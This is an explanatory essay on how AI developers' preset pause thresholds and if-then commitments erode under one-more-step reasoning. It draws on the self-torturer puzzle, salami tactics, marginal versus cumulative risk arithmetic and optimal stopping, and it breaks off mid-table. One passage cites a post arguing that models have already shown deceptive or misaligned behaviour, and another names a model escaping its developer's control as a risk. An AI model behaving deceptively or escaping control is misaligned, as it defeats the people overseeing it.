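# One More Step: How Preset AI Pause Thresholds Erode, and Whether Bright Lines Prevent It

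## What a preset pause threshold is and how one more step can undo it

A preset pause threshold is a condition, set in advance, at which AI training or deployment is to stop until stated safeguards exist. Companies that build the most capable AI models have published such conditions since 2023, and California law now requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. The hope is that people will decide what counts as too dangerous before the dangerous model exists, when no product launch depends on the answer, and will keep to that decision when the model arrives. The worry is that a company that reaches a threshold will seldom think it is the right place to stop, because the next model is only slightly riskier than the last one, which did no harm.

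Most of these thresholds belong to an *if-then commitment*. In the general form given in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky calls capability X the tripwire. Suppose a company publishes this promise: "If one of our models can break into a replica of a power grid's control system without human help, we will train nothing more capable until outside testers have spent a month trying, and failing, to make it do so for them." The ability to break in is the threshold, and the model's proven resistance to misuse is the safeguard. The company has to pause only if the safeguard isn't ready in time. A careful company would also act a little early, when its tests suggest that the ability is close, because tests can miss some of what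 a model can do.

### Who writes thresholds, and why

AI companies mostly write their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it helped invent the format for these policies. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve contained a clause on updating the policy.

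Governments have so far mostly told companies to set thresholds without specifying what those thresholds should be. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk and to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it also leaves the choice of thresholds to them.

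Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, drew on METR's work with companies to offer two practical reasons for binding a later decision-maker who will know more. An if-then commitment lets people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive sign the same document, since those who think the danger remote expect never to have to act on it. It also moves staff and money towards security early, because managers see that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model. Both benefits depend on people believing that the company would pause at the threshold. Managers who expect to waive the threshold when they reach it have much less reason to hire for security now.

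The older reason for binding oneself is distrust of one's own future judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a woman who wants to save for retirement but, each time she could put money aside, prefers "just one more trivial indulgence" first. She can protect her plan with a *precommitment*, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes a later change of mind or makes it impossible. She might sign up for automatic deductions from her pay, with a penalty for withdrawing the money. Odysseus used a precommitment when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive.

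A company's published policy binds it much less tightly than the mast bound Ulysses. It is more like another device the encyclopedia entry mentions, a promise to a concerned friend, which works only on someone who hates to break promises. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, left all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Karnofsky, an advocate of these commitments who disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and wanted regulation to take over eventually.

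### The one-more-step argument

Simple reasoning about taking one more step can wear down a preset pause threshold. A "step" here is any single decision to go further, such as a larger training run or a wider release.

1. The next step adds only a little risk.
2. Its benefit is definite.
3. The steps taken so far did no harm.
4. Therefore the next step should go ahead.
5. Once it has gone ahead without harm, premises 1 to 3 hold for the step after it.

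Conclusion: there is no step at which stopping, rather than stopping one step later, can be justified.

Line 4 follows from the premises only with the unstated assumption that a definite benefit outweighs a little risk, which is often true. Line 5 goes wrong by extending a sensible judgement about one decision to all of them. The list also never mentions the threshold. Setting a threshold two years ago does not make the step that crosses it more dangerous, so anyone who weighs only that step's risks and benefits will find no reason to treat it differently from the one before.

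The philosopher Warren Quinn described a pure case of this trap. He imagined a man, the "self-torturer", wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes electric current through his body. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every move is worth making. At the top he is rich but in agony, and would give up the whole fortune to be back at 0. He ends up there because he compares each setting only with its neighbour, not because his preferences change or he makes a mistake about any one setting.

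Unlike the self-torturer, an AI developer cannot try all the settings first to see where the harm begins. Each step carries a chance of disaster rather than a known amount of harm.

### Marginal and cumulative risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one step adds, measured against a stated baseline such as the company's previous model or its rivals' models. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that at least one step in a sequence causes disaster. The *hazard rate* links the two. It is the chance of disaster at the next step, given that none has happened yet.

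Take a hazard rate of 1% at every step. The chance of getting safely through one step is 0.99, through two steps 0.99 × 0.99, and through *n* steps 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For forty steps:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.67 = 0.33

So forty steps at 1% each give about a 33% chance of at least one disaster. Someone deciding at the outset whether to allow all forty faces that 33% risk. After thirty-nine steps without harm, the risk from the fortieth is still only 1%, so the one-more-step argument is right about that step. But a company that only ever considers the next step will never take the 33% risk into account.

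If the benefit of every step outweighs its 1% chance of disaster, counting everything the disaster would destroy, then taking all forty steps is better than taking none, so the total risk alone does not prove that anyone should stop. But the total can pass a limit that nobody is enforcing. A government that would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster overall reaches that limit after about ten steps at 1%, even though no single step will have seemed like the moment to object.

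The 1% was also constant, but later models may be more dangerous than earlier ones. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, the fortieth step is only 0.05 points riskier than the thirty-ninth. But its hazard rate is about 2%, twenty times that of the first step, and the cumulative risk over all forty steps is about 35%.

### Three ways a threshold erodes

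That last calculation shows that one way to lose a threshold is to compare each step only with the one before. In most safety-critical industries, the acceptable level of risk is an absolute figure. US aviation rules, for instance, allow no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers increasingly use marginal risk instead, and that they measure it against different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk rises across the industry while every company's comparison looks fine.

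The rival-based baseline is the most troubling of these, because it lets one company use another's weak safeguards to excuse its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, quotes the reasoning that, where similarly capable models already have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". That may well be true of a single release. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies also include in the baseline the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

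Another way is to treat survival as proof of safety. Premise 3 is a fact about the past, and it is easy to mistake it for strong evidence for premise 1 by reasoning that the risk must be small because nothing has gone wrong. A record without harm is some evidence of low risk, but a short record is weak evidence. Even at a hazard rate of 5% per step, ten steps in a row pass without harm about 60% of the time.

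People can also keep their reasoning about risk and instead reinterpret or rewrite the threshold when a model reaches it. Vague wording makes reinterpretation easy. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that phrases from company policies, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone building a weapon, were workable only while models failed even easy tests. A model that fails an easy test is far from the threshold on any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and by then the company has a finished model whose use depends on that decision.

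*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments of every kind, not only thresholds. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. Developers repeatedly removed numbers from threshold clauses. One Google DeepMind threshold, for instance, referred to AI that substantially accelerates research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version still referred to acceleration but replaced the figure with a comparison to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". Anthropic has also loosened its pause commitment.

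Meta's framework, as quoted by METR, made redrawing the threshold part of the procedure. Meta would pause development if a model appeared to make a catastrophic attack possible, then investigate whether an attacker still faced other barriers. If so, Meta would add the new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. This could be good risk analysis, but it also means that when a model reaches the threshold, Meta starts looking for reasons to conclude that it hasn't.

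### New information or a change of heart

Revising a threshold is not always a failure. People who set thresholds years ahead are guessing, and Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, so a good plan has to allow corrections. But it matters whether a company changed its plan because it learned something or because the time to pause had come.

*Time inconsistency* means abandoning a plan when the time comes to act on it, despite having judged it best beforehand and learned nothing unexpected since. Saving for retirement is the standard example. Months ahead, a woman would rather put money into her pension than spend it on a treat. On payday, with the treat close at hand, she prefers the treat, though she has learned nothing new about pensions. Later she regrets her choice.

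In the example of the invented company and the power grid, engineers might find that grid operators have replaced the vulnerable control software everywhere. A model that can break into the old version would then no longer threaten anyone, and dropping the threshold would be a response to new information. But if the model passes the test when a rival is three months behind and the launch date is set, the company is in the situation its promise was made for, and dropping the threshold is time inconsistency, however good the reasons feel.

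Real cases tend to fall between these. A company tests hardest when a model is near the threshold, so there is always new evidence at that point, and people who want to proceed will find some of it reassuring. A fair check is whether the people who wrote the threshold would have included an exception if they had foreseen the situation. Some proposals do include one. Painter described an "escape clause" that lets a developer continue if it believes the risk from others is already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse. The developer must then tell the authorities and the public, and call for the state to intervene. Unlike a company that meets those terms, one that comes up with an exception only after reaching the threshold has abandoned its plan.

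*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same check to the past. It imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that companies should pause because models have since done such things or come close. The obvious reply is that nobody in 2020 knew what such behaviour would look like in practice, and that people have since learned how much it matters. The dispute is over whether people did learn this or just got used to the behaviour.

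The newest proposal is also in dispute. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before each step up. The proposed limits are "evolving", which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is right if the limits move whenever a model reaches them, but hasty if they move only when safeguards improve.

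Three positions follow from this. The first is that somebody will always be able to justify the next step, so a threshold set in advance will give way when a model reaches it. The second is that judging each step on current evidence is sound, and a line drawn by people who knew less deserves no special authority. The third is that case-by-case judgement drifts, so some limits must be *bright lines*, which are sharp enough that everyone can see a crossing and are kept without weighing each case. The first position is a prediction and is compatible with either of the other two.

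## The case that the next step can always be justified

A preset pause threshold gives way if whoever reaches it has a good reason to take one more step, and an equally good reason to take the step after that. The purest argument that such reasons never run out comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), in which a man is paid $10,000 for each notch he turns up an electric shock, and each increase is too small to feel. Quinn ruled out ignorance as the explanation for the man's choices. In the passage that White (2017) quotes, each week opens with "a period of free experimentation", when the man can try any settings he likes before the dial goes back to its place. Even if he uses the first week to find out what setting 1,000 feels like, he still has a good reason to move from 0 to 1.

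### A circle of preferences

Write A > B for "he would rather be at A than at B", counting both the pain and the money. His preferences are then:

1 > 0, 2 > 1, 3 > 2, and so on up to 1,000 > 999, but 0 > 1,000.

Someone who prefers setting 2 to setting 1, and setting 1 to setting 0, would normally prefer 2 to 0. By the same reasoning, repeated, the man should prefer 1,000 to 0, since each notch was worth taking and he would have $10 million. In fact, he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular, so no setting is best. At every setting below 1,000 he prefers the next one up, and at 1,000 he prefers 0.

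On the standard theory of rational choice, nobody should pass up an option they prefer, all things considered, when they can have it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* applies this to every setting *n* from 0 to 999. The self-torturer would rather stop at setting *n* + 1 than at setting *n*, and he can, so stopping at *n* is a mistake. Quinn's own remedy was to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. That remedy is only as good as the reasons for sticking to a plan.

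Suppose the man resolved at the start to stop at 400. His resolution, like a pause threshold set years earlier, doesn't make the next step any worse, and moving to setting 401 pays another $10,000.

Quinn thought that most people resemble the self-torturer in some part of their lives. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples of eating, smoking and idleness.

The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), add a variant of the puzzle that is relevant to institutions. Their amnesiac self-torturer forgets each earlier move, attributes his pain to an old injury and expects no further offers. He makes the same choices as the ordinary self-torturer and ends in the same agony, yet it is hard to fault any of his choices. The ordinary self-torturer seems foolish only because he knows about the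 whole series. A manager who joined the company last year and has one release to approve knows less about the series than the ordinary self-torturer does.

### Differences too small to feel

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, rejected Quinn's argument. As Tenenbaum and Raffman recount their reply, neighbouring settings can differ in pain even if no single comparison reveals it. Suppose the self-torturer spends a trial period at many settings in different orders, describing each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and then gets a record of how often she used each description. Because the lowest setting never hurts and the highest is unbearable, the frequencies must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. She might choose "moderately painful" on 3.7% of her visits to one setting and 4% of her visits to the next, and "slightly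 painful" on the rest. She would never notice that difference in an afternoon, but it is evidence that the second setting hurts more on average. If she cares about pain, she has to decide how much money would compensate her for the increase, and eventually that amount will exceed the payment.

*Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), a blog post, reaches the same conclusion by averaging. If a hundred equal increments of pain are together not worth their hundred payments, the average increment isn't worth its payment either. Suppose the pain at the highest setting is as bad for the man as losing $20 million. His thousand moves earn him $10 million, so the average move earns him $10,000 but adds pain as bad as losing $20,000. Some of those moves must therefore have been bad bargains even when judged individually.

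This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that small harms count for nothing, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to cross a threshold. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe two ways smoking might cause cancer. In the first, each cigarette does a little lasting damage, which accumulates. In the second, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a fatal mutation, so the last is exactly as dangerous as the first. If the pleasure also stays constant, there is no point in the second case at which the risk starts to outweigh it, and standard theory leaves only two consistent policies, to smoke every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is absurd, because a person who smokes a few and then quits seems sensible. By the same logic, a parent could skip the child's car seat on one short trip only if willing to skip it on every such trip.

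A constant 1% hazard rate per training run works like the second kind of smoking. If the rate climbs instead, there may well be a tipping point, but a developer can't find it by trying the later steps in advance. So a company can accept from the averaging argument that some step in a long series must be a mistake, and still suppose that the mistake comes later.

### When the steps have an opponent

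The self-torturer has no opponent, but when a rival enforces the limit, small steps become a tactic. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami". Thomas Schelling, a theorist of bargaining and nuclear strategy, applied the idea to the Cold War in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, he was sure that a child had invented it. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in. If his parents allow that, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades, drifts a little deeper, and argues that it averages out because he goes back and forth. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

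*Salami slicing* means getting something an opponent would refuse as a whole by taking it in steps too small to refuse individually. It works because the threatened response is much larger than any one offence. A country may sincerely promise to fight for its border, but it won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. Nobody can define a commitment in enough detail to cover every such case, so some trespasses are always too small to trigger it, and usually nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. An intruder can test it at little risk by stopping one convoy, which he can call an accident if anyone protests and treat as a precedent otherwise.

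Each small encroachment that goes unanswered also weakens the case for answering the next. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviets take California and then going to war over Texas. He joked that the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because by giving up California the Americans had in effect told them they could have Texas.

In salami slicing, the slicer plans to take everything in small steps, and the defender dislikes each step but finds it too small to fight over. The self-torturer doesn't want to reach setting 1,000, and nobody is luring him there. Exposing the slicer's plan can help the defender, who may then see a trivial trespass as part of an invasion. The self-torturer can't be helped this way, because there is no plan behind his drift and he already knows where the dial leads.

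Both patterns can appear when a company faces a regulator. Suppose a regulator requires outside testers to have thirty days with every new model before release. The company releases its next model on day twenty-eight, because the testers have finished everything except their report. It releases the model after that on day twenty-five. Nobody inside the company is plotting against the rule, and an investigation would find no bad faith. Managers honestly see little value in two or three more days, just as the self-torturer sees little harm in one more notch. The regulator is in the position of Schelling's parents. To enforce the rule, officials would have to take a popular product off the market over two days of testing, and the next time over three days more than they had already let pass.

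Schelling added that salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviets built up their position in Cuba gradually until the Americans reacted, in the missile crisis of 1962. He suggested that a defender who can't draw every line clearly might do well to be "occasionally unreasonable" and punish some small trespasses, so that no intruder can count on a loophole. A superpower can do that more easily than a regulator, who normally has to treat like cases alike and defend the decision in court.

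### The ladder in the dark

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anyone built it. Towards the end of the book, they offer a parable, quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, in which competing AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Every rung but the top one multiplies their money by five, from $10 billion to $50 billion, then $250 billion, then $1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and "nobody knows where the ladder ends".

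Stopping is harder on this ladder than on Quinn's dial. Each notch on the dial pays $10,000, which means less to a man who already has $5 million, and Arntzenius and McCarthy used that fact to argue that he would eventually refuse another notch. On the ladder, each rung brings in four times everything the company already has, so the next step is always the most lucrative so far. The climbers also have no rising pain to warn them, and they feel fine on every rung until the last.

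The danger can rise with each safe rung. Suppose a company thinks the fatal rung is equally likely to be any one of the next ten. The chance that the next rung explodes is then 1 in 10. If it doesn't, the chance for the following rung is 1 in 9, then 1 in 8, and so on to certainty. Meanwhile, the company has been getting richer and more used to climbing. Other starting beliefs about the ladder would give different odds, so what a company should conclude from a run of safe rungs depends on what it believed at the start.

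The self-torturer can at least save himself by stopping, whereas a company that stops climbing the ladder can still die from a rival's next step. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why anyone would keep climbing. They describe an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks that quitting would hardly change the odds. They also quote Elon Musk, who said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that given the choice between spectator and participant, "I'd rather be a participant." But they think people overrate this explanation, and they give more weight to optimism and to researchers having grown used to risks that would horrify a bridge engineer.

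The parable assumes that some rung kills everyone and that nobody can tell in advance which one. Many AI developers deny this, and a developer who rejects either assumption isn't making the climbers' mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares need the rest of their book to argue for both. But the parable does apply to developers who accept the danger and disagree only about how far off it is. Because they don't know which rung is fatal, they can all agree that the climb must end and still find no reason to stop at the current one.

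A limit meant for the total risk of AI development allows almost any total if developers apply it to each new model separately. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Faust parameter*, the highest chance of human extinction he would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his at 2% for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that someone who judged 2% acceptable for one new model would presumably accept it for the next, and for every rival's model too. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of survival would fall below half at the thirty-fifth release (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

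### Marginal risk, smaller steps and more developers

Comparing each release with what is already available makes this mistake easy, because the comparison shows only the difference between them. Critics of marginal-risk reasoning regard it as an excuse, and some compare AI companies to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, and its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless, they surely can't conclude that their own carelessness is now acceptable.

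They can't, but in this case an honest calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points. A rival's risk excuses a company only where the same harm would happen anyway. If an attacker can get equally good help from a rival's model, withholding help from him changes little. But if the fear is that the company's own model will escape its control, the existence of other uncontrollable models doesn't reduce that risk.

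When risks are large, though, accurate marginal figures can leave out most of the danger. If three companies each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same global catastrophe, the total risk is 87.5%. Without any one of them, it would still be 75%. Each company can therefore say, correctly, that its own departure would lower the risk by only 12.5 percentage points. Those three reductions add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points of the total risk that no company counts as its own.

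The critics also say that a company can make any step acceptable by making it smaller. If a rule forbids any release with more than a 1% chance of disaster, a company planning a leap in capability that carries a 10% chance can divide it into twenty releases at about 0.53% each. Each release passes, but the chance of disaster over all twenty is still 10%. This criticism is right about any rule that limits the size of a step but not the number of steps. A limit on the total risk a company may add in a year would close that gap, because twenty small releases would count as much toward it as one large one.

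There are also practical limits on how finely a company can slice its work, because each training run and safety test has fixed costs. Small steps may be safer if people examine each model carefully before they build the next, which is the main argument for judging steps one at a time. But that benefit comes from what people learn between steps, so a company that splits a leap into twenty releases and learns nothing along the way hasn't made it any safer.

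The critics' other charge is that the number of developers multiplies the risk. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, they say, the world's risk goes up by 10%. This is nearly right for independent risks, where the exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%. But multiplying greatly overstates the total when the individual risks are large, since ten companies at 20% each create a total risk of about 89%, not 200%. It also overstates the total when the companies' risks are linked. They all build on similar technology, and if that technology is safe, it may be safe for everyone. In the extreme case where all ten fail together or not at all, the total is 1%.

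Multiplying one company's risk by the number of companies therefore gives an upper limit on the total risk, provided each company's own risk stays the same. But each company's risk may rise as more companies join, because a tenth competitor can push the other nine to hurry.

### How a moving baseline lets every company through

When a company measures its new model against its rivals' latest models, it uses a baseline that those rivals keep raising, and its own model then raises the baseline for them. The "boiling frog" effect that Ziosi and colleagues described works this way, and it can happen even if every company is honest at every step.

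In a hypothetical example, three companies, A, B and C, follow the same cautious-sounding rule of releasing nothing that adds more than half a percentage point to the risk from models already available. A model's risk is the yearly chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Attackers in this example choose the most dangerous model available, so the riskiest model sets the risk for the whole world. That risk starts at 1%.

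| Release | Company | Riskiest model before | New model | Increase the company reports | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 | C | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | A | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 12 | C | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

After four releases each, the companies have raised the yearly risk from 1% to 7%. They all kept the rule, and their reports were all true. B's first model added only half a point because A's model was already out.

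Company A's second model is 1.5 points riskier than its first, three times the increase the rule seems to allow. It passed because B and C had raised the baseline in the meantime. If every company had compared each new model with its own previous one, the riskiest model after twelve releases would have been at 3%. The rule would have blocked anything above 1.5%, starting with B's first release, if they had all kept the original 1% as the baseline.

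The baseline goes up much more easily than it comes down. If A withdraws its latest model, the world's risk falls only to the level set by the next most dangerous model. If a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), nobody can recall the copies.

People can also become complacent through a favourable comparison when there is no race. Yudkowsky and Soares cite anaesthesia, where from the 1950s between 1 and 10 patients died per 10,000 procedures, a rate that hardly moved for more than two decades. It later fell about a hundredfold, after anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards. According to an explanation they quote, anaesthetists had grown used to a death rate that was exemplary compared with the rest of health care, so they put each death down to bad luck.

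### Stopping without an exact place to stop

All of this assumes that if no step stands out as the one to stop at, then stopping at any step is arbitrary and unjustifiable. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject that assumption, and on this point they are convincing. They argue that most of what people do consists of *vague projects*, which have no definite moment of completion. Suppose someone writing a book puts down the Sunday newspaper at four o'clock and goes back to work. Reading one more article would not have kept her from finishing the book, but she was still right to stop, because if she always read one more, she would never finish it.

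They describe two perspectives on such a choice. She can ask what is best at this moment, or whether she is doing enough over the whole period to finish. The second perspective *requires* her to write often enough. It *permits* her to write at four o'clock on that Sunday, even though the newspaper would be more fun, but doesn't require her to. So a series of choices can be irrational as a whole even if no single choice in it is.

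On this account, the self-torturer has two vague projects, to make a decent amount of money and to live a life mostly free of pain. The first gives her a reason not to stop at 0, and the second allows her to stop well before the pain becomes unbearable. She may stop at 25 or at 26 without having to show that one is better than the other. If she were offered a single notch with no others to follow, she should take it. The same reasoning justifies a smoker who quits after a few cigarettes, and a government that stops after taking ten 1% risks because it won't accept a total risk above about 10%. Both may refuse the next step even though it is no worse than the last one they took.

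Other philosophers doubt the details. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the wish to avoid pain is graded rather than vague, because less pain is always better. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* argues that their case fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. Part of the dispute is whether the puzzle is a version of the *sorites*, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, so that eventually a single grain counts as one. Neither objection justifies continuing to turn the dial. If pain is graded, the averaging argument applies, and some notches add more pain than the payment is worth. If the puzzle is a sorites, it has the same flaw as the argument about sand, which nobody accepts as proof that a single grain is a heap.

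So the one-more-step argument is wrong to conclude that there is no step at which anyone could justify stopping. But its prediction that people will carry on still stands, because they are always permitted to stop but never required to at any particular step. Tenenbaum and Raffman say the self-torturer may stop at 25 but doesn't have to. If she planned to stop at 25 but stopped at 26 instead, they say, she did nothing irrational. A company that passes its threshold by one step could say the same of itself, and its managers could say it again at the next step, as long as the total remained acceptable.

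Their solution also relies on advantages that AI developers lack. The self-torturer has explored the whole dial, so she can be confident of stopping while the pain is still bearable. She also makes every choice in the series herself and will live with the result, so she can consider the series as a whole. Nobody is in that position across companies A, B and C. A could stop at a sensible point in its own series, and the world's risk would still rise with the next releases from B and C.

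## The case for judging each step on current evidence

The self-torturer gets into trouble because his preferences are circular, which expected values can't be. If a plan worth 102 is better than one worth 101, and that one is better than one worth 100, then the first is better than the last. So a developer with honest estimates of the next step's risks and gains may be able to decide one step at a time without ending up somewhere it wouldn't have chosen at the outset. On this view, a threshold written two years ago is an old estimate that people who now know more should replace.

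### A test for one step

Let *V* be the value of everything a disaster would destroy, *b* the gain from one more step, and *h* the hazard rate at that step. A developer who stops keeps *V*. One who goes ahead has *V* + *b* with probability 1 − *h*, and nothing with probability *h*. On average, then, the step is worth taking if

(1 − *h*)(*V* + *b*) > *V*

Multiplying out the left side gives *V* + *b* − *h*(*V* + *b*) > *V*. Taking *V* from both sides leaves *b* > *h*(*V* + *b*), and therefore

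*h* < *b* / (*V* + *b*)

The right-hand side is the highest hazard worth accepting. With *V* = 100 and *b* = 2, it is 2/102, or about 1.96%, so a step with a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking and one with a 3% chance isn't. Earlier steps matter only through what they have added to *V*, and the preset threshold doesn't appear.

Much depends on what *V* includes. On the ladder in Yudkowsky and Soares's parable, each rung multiplies a company's money by five, so the gain from the next rung is 4*V* and the highest hazard worth accepting is 4/5, or 80%. If the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten, a company that counts only its own money will try nine of them, with a 90% chance of killing everyone along the way. The company's arithmetic is correct, but its *V* leaves out everyone else's lives.

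### Good steps add up

Write *V*₀ for the value at the start, *V*ₙ for the value after *n* safe steps, and *E*ₙ for the expected value of a plan to take exactly *n* steps and stop. The plan pays off only if every step goes safely:

*E*ₙ = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ) *V*ₙ

Dropping the last step gives *E*ₙ₋₁. When we divide one by the other, everything cancels except the last step:

*E*ₙ / *E*ₙ₋₁ = (1 − *h*ₙ) *V*ₙ / *V*ₙ₋₁

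If step *n* passes the test, the top of that fraction is larger than the bottom, so adding the step improves the whole plan. If every step passes, each plan is better than the one before it, and the full sequence is better than never starting. Small steps alone therefore create no paradox. If a series of steps turns out to be worse than never starting, at least one step must have failed the test, or the figures were wrong.

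The test also rejects a risky leap that has been split into smaller steps. Suppose the earlier leap, with its 10% chance of disaster, would gain 5 on a stake of 100. The highest hazard worth accepting for that gain is about 4.8%, so the leap fails. Each of the twenty smaller releases has a hazard of about 0.53% but brings only a twentieth of the gain. That lowers the limit for the first release to about 0.25%, so it fails too.

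### When looking one step ahead is enough

The mathematics of optimal stopping, which studies when to quit a process that one can end at any stage, mostly dispels the worry that looking only one step ahead leads to trouble later. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the statistician Thomas Ferguson's textbook on the subject, analyses the *one-stage look-ahead rule*, under which one stops as soon as stopping now is worth at least as much as taking one more step and then stopping. This rule is a more general form of the test above.

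If the figures are accurate, continuing is right whenever the rule recommends it, because taking one step and then stopping already beats stopping now, and the best plan that continues is at least as good as that. Someone who looks only one step ahead can therefore err only by stopping too early. For example, if the payoffs for stopping at successive stages are 1, 0 and 2, they stop at 1 and miss the 2.

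The rule is always right when the problem is *monotone*, meaning that once the rule calls for stopping, it would call for stopping at every later stage, whatever happened in between. For a process with a finite number of stages, the proof works backwards from the end. At the next-to-last stage, only one step remains, so looking one step ahead is enough and the rule is right. If the rule calls for stopping both there and at the stage before, no plan that continues from the earlier stage can do better than stopping, and the same reasoning carries back to the present. AI development fits this pattern if hazards never fall and gains never grow. Each step adds to *V*, which lowers the highest hazard worth accepting, so if one step fails the test, every later step would fail it too.

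The textbook's example is a burglar who loses everything if he gets caught. In the version in *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, he also has an initial fortune to lose. His best rule is to retire once his fortune reaches the average haul multiplied by the odds of getting away. If he has a 99% chance of getting away, or odds of 99 to 1, and takes 2 each time, he should retire at 198. Starting from 100, that means 49 jobs. He should stop then because he has more to lose, even though the jobs are no more dangerous than before.

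His expected fortune under that plan is about 121, the highest he can achieve, but his chance of getting caught before he retires is about 39%. Many people would refuse a 39% chance of losing everything for an average gain of 21%, certainly if "everything" meant the human race. They can accept the whole derivation and still refuse, because the test assumes that doubling the chance of disaster is exactly twice as bad. A limit on total risk, like the imagined government's 10% limit earlier, is not part of the test and would have to be added.

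### Three steps or seven

The case for stepwise judgement depends on an accurate estimate of the hazard. Suppose the stake is 100, each step adds 2, and the true hazard starts at 0.5% and rises by half a percentage point with each step. One company knows the true hazards, while another believes they are half as large.

| Step | True hazard | Hazard the second company believes | Highest hazard worth accepting | Chance of disaster so far | Expected value of a plan that stops here |
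|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.96% | 0.5% | 101.5 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.50% | 1.92% | 1.5% | 102.4 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 1.89% | 3.0% | 102.8 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.00% | 1.85% | 4.9% | 102.7 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.82% | 7.3% | 102.0 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 1.50% | 1.79% | 10.1% | 100.7 |
| 7 | 3.5% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 13.2% | 98.9 |
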